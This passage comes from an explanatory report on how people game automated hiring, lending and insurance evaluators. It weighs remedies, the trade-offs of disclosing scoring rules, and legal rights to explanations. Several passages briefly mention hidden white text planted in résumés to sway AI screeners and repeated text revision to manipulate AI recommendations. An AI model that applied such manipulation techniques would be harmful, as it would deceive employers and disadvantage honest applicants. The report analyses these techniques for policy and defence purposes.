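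Several employers could also accept the result of a single supervised test. This would save applicants time, but one bad day would hurt their chances with all of those employers, and the higher stakes would give them more reason to buy coaching. An employer that adds only a few work trials may even learn less than before if sellers of AI help respond as they do in Vaccari's model.

### Catching and penalising people who game

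Detection leaves the scoring rule alone and punishes people for gaming it. How much this harms honest people depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose an employer finds hidden text in a résumé. If it deletes the text and scores the rest, an applicant whose file contained a stray watermark loses nothing. If it rejects her, she loses her chance at the job, and if it also shares her name with other employers, she may lose her chance at many other jobs.

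Deletion alone does not deter applicants, since those who fail are no worse off for trying. It may also miss some attempts. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) ran a small simulation with 104 invented documents and found that about 17% of the attacks still succeeded when filters were the only defense. Employers therefore have some reason to add a penalty, but a larger penalty does more harm to applicants the detector wrongly flags.

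When a check deters gaming, its accusations also become less reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants game the screener, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest applicants. It flags 40 gamers and about 10 honest people, so roughly four in five flags are correct. If the penalty then deters all but 10 gamers, the check catches 8 of those 10 and still flags about 10 honest people, so more than half the flags are wrong. A recruiter who learned to trust the check in its first year may not notice the change.

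A lender can also check a borrower's claims by asking for payslips and bank statements, which would have caught some of the changes that the European bank's officers made. A salaried borrower can find these papers in minutes, but someone who earns cash from several employers may have none, and the lender may refuse her even though she told the truth.

Audits can concentrate on organisations that submit many cases. A health programme may pay insurers more for patients whose records show more illness, which gives insurers a reason to record extra diagnoses. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), by Trenton Chang and colleagues, treats the choice of insurer like the choice of treatment in a medical trial and estimates how the recorded diagnoses of similar patients would differ under different insurers. An auditor can then start with the insurers that appear to add the most diagnoses.

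Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this method can rank organisations by their willingness to game, although it cannot measure exactly how willing each one is. They tested it on simulated data and applied it to US diagnosis records. The method might suit a bank with thousands of loans per officer, but it could not assess a jobseeker who sends one résumé.

A ranking always puts some insurer at the top, even if all of them game very little. An insurer could also rank highly because its patients are sicker in ways the data do not show. It would then have to pay for an audit, and if it responded by recording fewer genuine illnesses, its patients could suffer too. Using the ranking only to decide whom to investigate first limits this harm.

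### Rewarding actions that build merit

An evaluator can try to make useful effort the best way to raise a score, rather than trying to stop people from responding to the score at all. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam that leads students to study and gain general knowledge. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyses when a scoring rule can achieve this.

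Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 3 points to each. An hour spent memorising old test answers adds 4 points to the test only, and an hour spent copying adds 4 points to the homework only. If the grade depends only on the test, students gain most by memorising, and if it depends only on homework, they gain most by copying. But if each counts for half, studying adds 3 points to the grade while memorising or copying adds only 2, so students gain most by studying even if the teacher doesn't detect or punish the other two.

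Changing the weights on the test and homework doesn't work if cheating is too easy. Suppose memorising and copying each add 7 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 3.5 points on both the test and the homework, which beats studying however the teacher weights them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can encourage studying only if no mix of other activities produces equally good results with less effort. They also prove that if any rule that never penalises better results can encourage studying, a simple weighted sum can too. The teacher would therefore have to change the activities, perhaps by writing new test questions each year so that memorising old answers is less useful.

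The evaluator also has to know which actions build merit, the causal problem that Miller and colleagues identified. When the rule works, anyone who relies on the score benefits because applicants are better qualified. But people who lack the time or money to improve may still lose places. A student with an evening job has less time to study, just as she had less time for coaching. She can fall equally far behind, although this is not displacement in the strict sense because the person who takes her place is better qualified by then.

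### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Who gains | Who pays | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on features that are easy to change | People who do not game, and users of the score | Good candidates whose merit shows mainly in those features | Moderate: theory and a field experiment with 1,557 people |
| Employer rewrites every résumé | Applicants with weak AI tools or none | Applicants with better tools and good writers, when places are limited | Limited: a theorem and a test on 520 résumés |
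| Lottery near the cut-off | People who would otherwise have to game to keep up | Qualified people just above the line who lose by chance | Mainly theoretical |
| Supervised work samples | Able people who lost out to polished or gamed applications | Applicants with little spare time, and employers | Indirect: depends on the task and on who drops out |
| Detection and penalties | Honest candidates near the cut-off | People facing wrongful accusations or lacking documents | Good that checks catch some gaming, weak on how much penalties deter |
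| Rewarding actions that build merit | People able to improve, and users of the score | People without the time or money to improve | Mainly theoretical, and requires knowing what builds merit |

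## Disclosing how the evaluator works

Suppose a lender refuses two people and tells both that they are using too much of their available credit. One pays down her card with her wages, and the other pays his down with a loan from a relative. The same explanation helps one borrower improve and the other game the score. If the lender explained nothing, some applicants would still learn the rule from a friend who works there or a paid adviser.

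Publishing a rule narrows the kind of knowledge gap that divided Boston's families, but it also lets more people game the rule. When the rule is secret, only insiders and people who can pay for advice can game it.

### How serious is the threat?

The people with the strongest reason to study a rule are often the ones it is meant to catch. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of police who use a set of warning signs to decide which cars to search for drugs. Innocent drivers have little reason to learn the signs because they risk only a short delay, but smugglers risk prison, and a large smuggling network has the resources to work the signs out. Once the network knows them, the police miss more of its cars, and a larger share of the people they stop are innocent drivers and petty criminals.

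Disclosure can also weaken an evaluator's defences. Frequent changes to its rule protect it less if it has to explain each one. People can also abuse a right to correct their records by removing information that is accurate but unflattering. Bambauer and Zarsky see Europe's "right to be forgotten" as partly an example of this. In the case that established it, a Spanish man made Google stop listing old news reports about debts he had since resolved. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that a reader could have given the old debts their proper weight.

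But they say the alternatives can do harm. An evaluator that constantly changes a secret rule reduces gaming overall, but the most dedicated people and those with the most resources can still game it. One that relies on things people can hardly change, such as postcode or occupation, may make more mistakes about people from poor neighbourhoods.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that companies and governments cite gaming far too readily as a reason for secrecy. Disclosure does harm only if the scored feature is loosely tied to merit, people can change it for less than the decision is worth to them, they know how it combines with other features, and the change leads to a wrong decision.

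One of their examples is an employer that prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. Knowing about this rule would not help an applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall to game it, but it would let her point out that short people have an advantage on the lower shelves. Keeping the rule secret would protect the employer only from her objection.

Cofone and Strandburg also point out that the evaluator chooses how easy its rule is to game. It can invest in better proxies or keep poor ones secret, and secrecy may serve its interests even when the public would benefit more from better proxies.

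Their case is weaker for today's résumé screeners than it was for the systems of 2019. They argued that complex rules are hard to game because an applicant would have to change many features in a coordinated way. A chatbot can now make those changes to a résumé in seconds. They also expected evaluators to check claims against outside records, which a lender can do much more easily than an employer with 300 applications. Their argument still holds well for features that are hard to change or that the evaluator can verify.

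### How secrecy can make an evaluator less accurate

An evaluator designed to account for gaming sets a high pass mark and depends on qualified people raising their scores enough to reach it. If they don't know the pass mark, they may aim for the wrong score.

In group A of the earlier example, the 500 candidates with honest scores of at least 0.5 are qualified. Everyone can raise their score by up to 0.25, so a published pass mark of 0.75 produces no errors. The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps the mark secret and everyone makes the same guess.

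| What candidates believe the mark is | What they do | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (correct) | Those from 0.50 to 0.75 raise their scores to 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Those from 0.45 to 0.70 raise their scores to 0.70 and fail | 250 |
| 0.80 | Those from 0.55 to 0.80 raise their scores to 0.80 and pass | 50 |

Half the qualified candidates fail if the guess is slightly too low, and most of those who fail have also spent resources on gaming. A slightly high guess excludes fewer people, but those who pass spend more than they needed to.

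*Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the extra error caused by keeping a decision rule secret the "price of opacity". The paper estimates it using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. Simulated borrowers looked at other people's features and results, guessed the rule and changed features such as their card utilisation. When they had seen only a few results, secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. After 4,096 results, the loss was still about 4 points.

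Qualified borrowers with few contacts did worst. Among those who would have passed under a published rule, about half failed when they had seen only a few results. The researchers also used Prosper's real social network to see what individual borrowers could have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have got a loan by applying honestly, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her features and failed.

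A model determined how these borrowers behaved, and the study used Prosper's own risk ratings as a proxy for their true creditworthiness. The simulated lender also hid its rule from borrowers while assuming they knew it. A lender that could predict borrowers' guesses about the rule would do better, and in some cases secrecy improves accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that a lender cannot assume secrecy is safe, but the loss at a real lender could be much larger or smaller.

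An evaluator and the people it judges may also have different interests in disclosure. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that publishing an algorithm often benefits the firm but not necessarily its users. In the table, however, disclosure helps both sides. Qualified candidates no longer waste money on a wrong guess or lose a place they deserve. Unqualified candidates who would have paid to reach 0.70 and failed can see that 0.75 is out of reach and keep their money.

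### What a partial hint can do

An evaluator can also give people true but partial information about how it works. A technology company might say that its interviews will cover binary trees, a way of organising data, without revealing the questions. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that partial disclosure can make an evaluator more accurate than either silence or full disclosure.

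In one of their examples, rescaled here, 1,000 candidates have honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 200. Only the 50 who score at least 190 are qualified. The pass mark is 200, the highest possible score, and each extra point costs a candidate 1% of what a place is worth. If the evaluator publishes the pass mark, everyone above 100 raises their score to 200. All 50 qualified candidates get in, but so do 450 unqualified ones.

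Suppose the evaluator instead says that the mark is either 180 or 200, and candidates think there is a 90% chance that it is 180. Candidates who could reach 180 will not usually raise their score by another 20 points just to gain the remaining 10% chance of being accepted. Only those who already score above 190 find it worth going to 200. The evaluator now accepts every qualified candidate and nobody else.

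The result is perfectly accurate, but accuracy does not measure what unqualified people lose. The 450 with honest scores between 90 and 180 raise them to 180 and fail, each spending on average 45% of what a place is worth. The evaluator has not lied, but it benefits from people's false belief. The method also requires the evaluator to know what people believe. If they thought the two marks equally likely, the same hint would lead many more of them to aim for 200.

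Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed pass mark at or above the true standard, publishing it keeps false negatives as low as any hint could. Staying silent never produces more false positives than publishing does. A lender worried about defaults therefore has a reason to prefer silence, while a creditworthy borrower has a reason to want the rule published.

Other hints help only people who can act on them. Suppose Maya and Leah are equally likely to repay a loan, and each scores three points below a lender's pass mark. The lender tells both that a lower card balance would add five points. Maya pays down her card with savings she will need next month, and she passes. Leah has no savings and still fails. If the lender then notices people moving money around and raises the mark by five points, Leah will be eight points short. A hint that the lender counts reported rent could have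 helped Leah more, because she always pays on time and could have asked her landlord to report her payments.

### When disclosure widens a gap

Whether more information narrows the gap between two groups depends on what each group already knows and how easily it can respond. Avasarala and colleagues analyse this for people who combine the evaluator's disclosures with what they already believe.

In a simple version of their model, a feature has a true weight of 1 in the score, and changing it is twice as hard for group B as for group A. People in A raise their scores by the weight they believe the feature has, and people in B by half as much. After full disclosure, people in A therefore raise their scores by 1 point and people in B by 0.5, whatever they believed before.

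| Belief before disclosure | A's gain before | B's gain before | A's lead before | A's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A knows that the feature counts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither group knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B knows | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both think it counts twice as much as it does | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Disclosure narrows the gap in the first case because B lacked both knowledge and means, and disclosure supplies the knowledge. When neither group knew the rule, B gains from disclosure but A gains more. When only B knew the rule, publishing it removes B's only advantage.

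The first case probably describes most coaching and paid credit advice, where richer people also tend to know more. The third may describe free tricks such as white text if poorer applicants hear about them first, but no study has shown that they do.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. When Avasarala and colleagues subtract people's effort from their benefits, they often find that the gap is smallest at a moderate level of disclosure. One reason is the wasted effort described earlier, which is greatest among people who can change their features easily. An evaluator could therefore narrow the gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

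The same problem arises when an evaluator adjusts its rule to treat groups more equally, for example by requiring similar acceptance rates. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how publishing the adjustment can let an advantaged group exploit it, sometimes leaving a wider gap between groups than no adjustment would. In their model, hiding the adjustment lets in fewer qualified people and leads both groups to spend more on gaming. They propose publishing a list of possible adjustments without saying which one applies, so that people learn from repeated attempts. This might suit someone who applies for many small loans, but a person who applies for one mortgage has little chance to learn.

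*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) also finds that complete secrecy is not always best for the evaluator. It suggests that regulators could limit how vague an evaluator may be and let the evaluator choose within that limit.

### Choosing what to disclose

"Transparency" can mean publishing a formula or telling one applicant that the software misread her résumé. The table compares some of the options.

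| What the evaluator discloses | How it helps honest people | How it helps people who game |
|---|---|---|
| The factors it scores | They can challenge irrelevant factors and supply missing evidence | They know what to change, but not how much each change is worth |
| The exact weights and pass mark | They can see whether they qualify and avoid wasted effort | They can find the cheapest way to pass |
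| The reasons for one decision | They can correct mistakes and learn what to improve | They learn which change to try next |
| The data it holds about the applicant | They can find errors in it | They can check whether false information got through |
| The AI model it uses | Researchers can test that model for bias | They can try many versions of an application on the same model |
| Test results by group | They have evidence that the evaluator treats their group worse | Almost nothing |

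Most honest applicants would probably benefit most from seeing the reasons for the decision about them and the data behind it. Suppose screening software misses an accounting qualification because it appears in an unusual part of the résumé. A copy of the extracted record would show the applicant the mistake, whereas knowing the exact weight given to qualifications would not help her. She could then send the certificate, which someone without the qualification could not do. This protection against false claims is weaker if the employer doesn't check corrections.

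Disclosing a list of factors without their weights is also fairly safe. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus already do this. Telling applicants that an employer considers education gives away little, since they would have guessed it. A list is more dangerous when it reveals something unexpected and easy to change, such as a bonus for using a particular phrase.

Weights matter more to gamers because they show where a pound or an hour will raise the score most. If the evaluator can build a rule that stays accurate after publication, as the researchers in Kenya tried to do, it can publish the weights too, which would spare honest people from guessing.

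An honest applicant gains little from knowing which AI model an employer uses, unless she is willing to rewrite her application to suit it, but a gamer can use the model for practice. The most successful method of manipulating AI recommendations was to test and revise text repeatedly, and an applicant who knew the employer's model could do the same with a cover letter. Naming the model to an auditor instead of applicants avoids most of this risk.

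Publishing test results by group does not show anyone how to raise a score. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes that evaluators disclose their error rates, and that high or unequal rates trigger further investigation. It argues that this can be done without encouraging gaming or revealing trade secrets. However, an employer rarely learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it cannot easily count its false negatives. It can publish how often each group passes, but a difference in pass rates does not by itself show that the evaluator made mistakes.

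Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that evaluators should disclose a system's variables and weights and also describe the data they trained it on. If a screening system learned from the past decisions of managers who rarely hired women, that history may reveal more than the system's list of factors, and knowing it would not help an applicant raise her score.

### Legal rights to reasons and scores

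American credit law comes close to giving applicants both the reasons for a decision and the data behind it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can also get a free copy of her credit report and dispute errors, but she does not get the scoring formula. Bambauer and Zarsky describe the rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act as carefully limited to prevent gaming and keep the records accurate.

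A borrower can still use these reasons to game the evaluator, for example by paying down her card balance with a relative's money. A notice that cites missed payments is much harder to exploit.

The leading EU case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

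An explanation such as "You would have passed with €200 less debt" is useful to an honest borrower, but it also tells someone who wants to game the evaluator exactly how much money to move. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or personal credit scoring, to make certain decisions with serious effects. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk. The 2025 ruling does not depend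 on this timetable because it rests on existing data protection law.

American jobseekers generally have weaker rights than borrowers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The summary compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it reveals little that would help someone game the tool, but it also doesn't tell a rejected applicant why she failed. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

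Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. Applicants learn that software may read their résumés, but get no information they could correct. California's privacy regulations will require more from January 2027. Many businesses that replace human judgement with automated technology in important decisions, including hiring, will have to explain the technology's logic and the outcome to people who ask.

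### The case against Eightfold

In January 2026, two jobseekers sued Eightfold, a company whose software helps large employers assess applicants. They alleged that it compiled information about applicants and scored them from 0 to 5 on their likely success in a job, without letting them see or dispute the results. They argued that these assessments were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also governs credit reports. Eightfold denied collecting data from social media and said it relied on information from applicants and its customers.

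If the argument succeeded, jobseekers would gain rights that borrowers already have. An employer that planned to reject an applicant because of such a report would first have to give her a copy and a description of her rights. If the report gave her the wrong job title or left out three years of experience, she could have it corrected before being rejected.

The number alone would be much less useful, because an applicant who learns that she scored 2.1 out of 5 does not know whether she lacks a skill or the software misread her résumé. Repeated scores can also help people game the system. An applicant who could edit her résumé and see a new score each time would soon find out which words raised it. Giving applicants one score for each real application, together with the underlying data, would make such experiments much slower while still allowing corrections.

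### The penalty for admitting AI use

Employers and teachers may also ask the people they judge to disclose whether they used AI. In 13 experiments described in *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that participants trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI for a task. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor admitted using AI for grading.

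The penalty appeared whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and softer wording did not remove it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. These experiments measured trust in a range of working relationships, so they do not show how many interviews an applicant would lose by admitting that a chatbot edited her letter.

A rule that requires applicants to disclose their use of AI can still put honest applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose an applicant who used AI has a 20% chance of an interview if the employer doesn't know, 16% if she admits it and 5% if she hides it and the employer finds out. She does better by hiding it unless she expects at least about a 27% chance of being found out. The recruiters who tried to pick out letters written with ChatGPT did no better than chance, so an applicant may reasonably expect not to be caught.

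Applicants who wrote their own letters have more to gain from disclosure, since recruiters gave the best unaided letters more credit when they knew the applicants had not used ChatGPT. But they get this credit only if employers believe them, and employers have little reason to do so if applicants who used AI can safely deny it.

An employer's AI screener may also prefer AI writing and give a higher score to an applicant who used a chatbot, while a recruiter may trust her less if she discloses it. An employer that permits AI could avoid part of this conflict by asking every applicant whether they used it and keeping the answers from whoever scores the applications. Applicants who didn't trust the employer to do that would still have a reason to lie.
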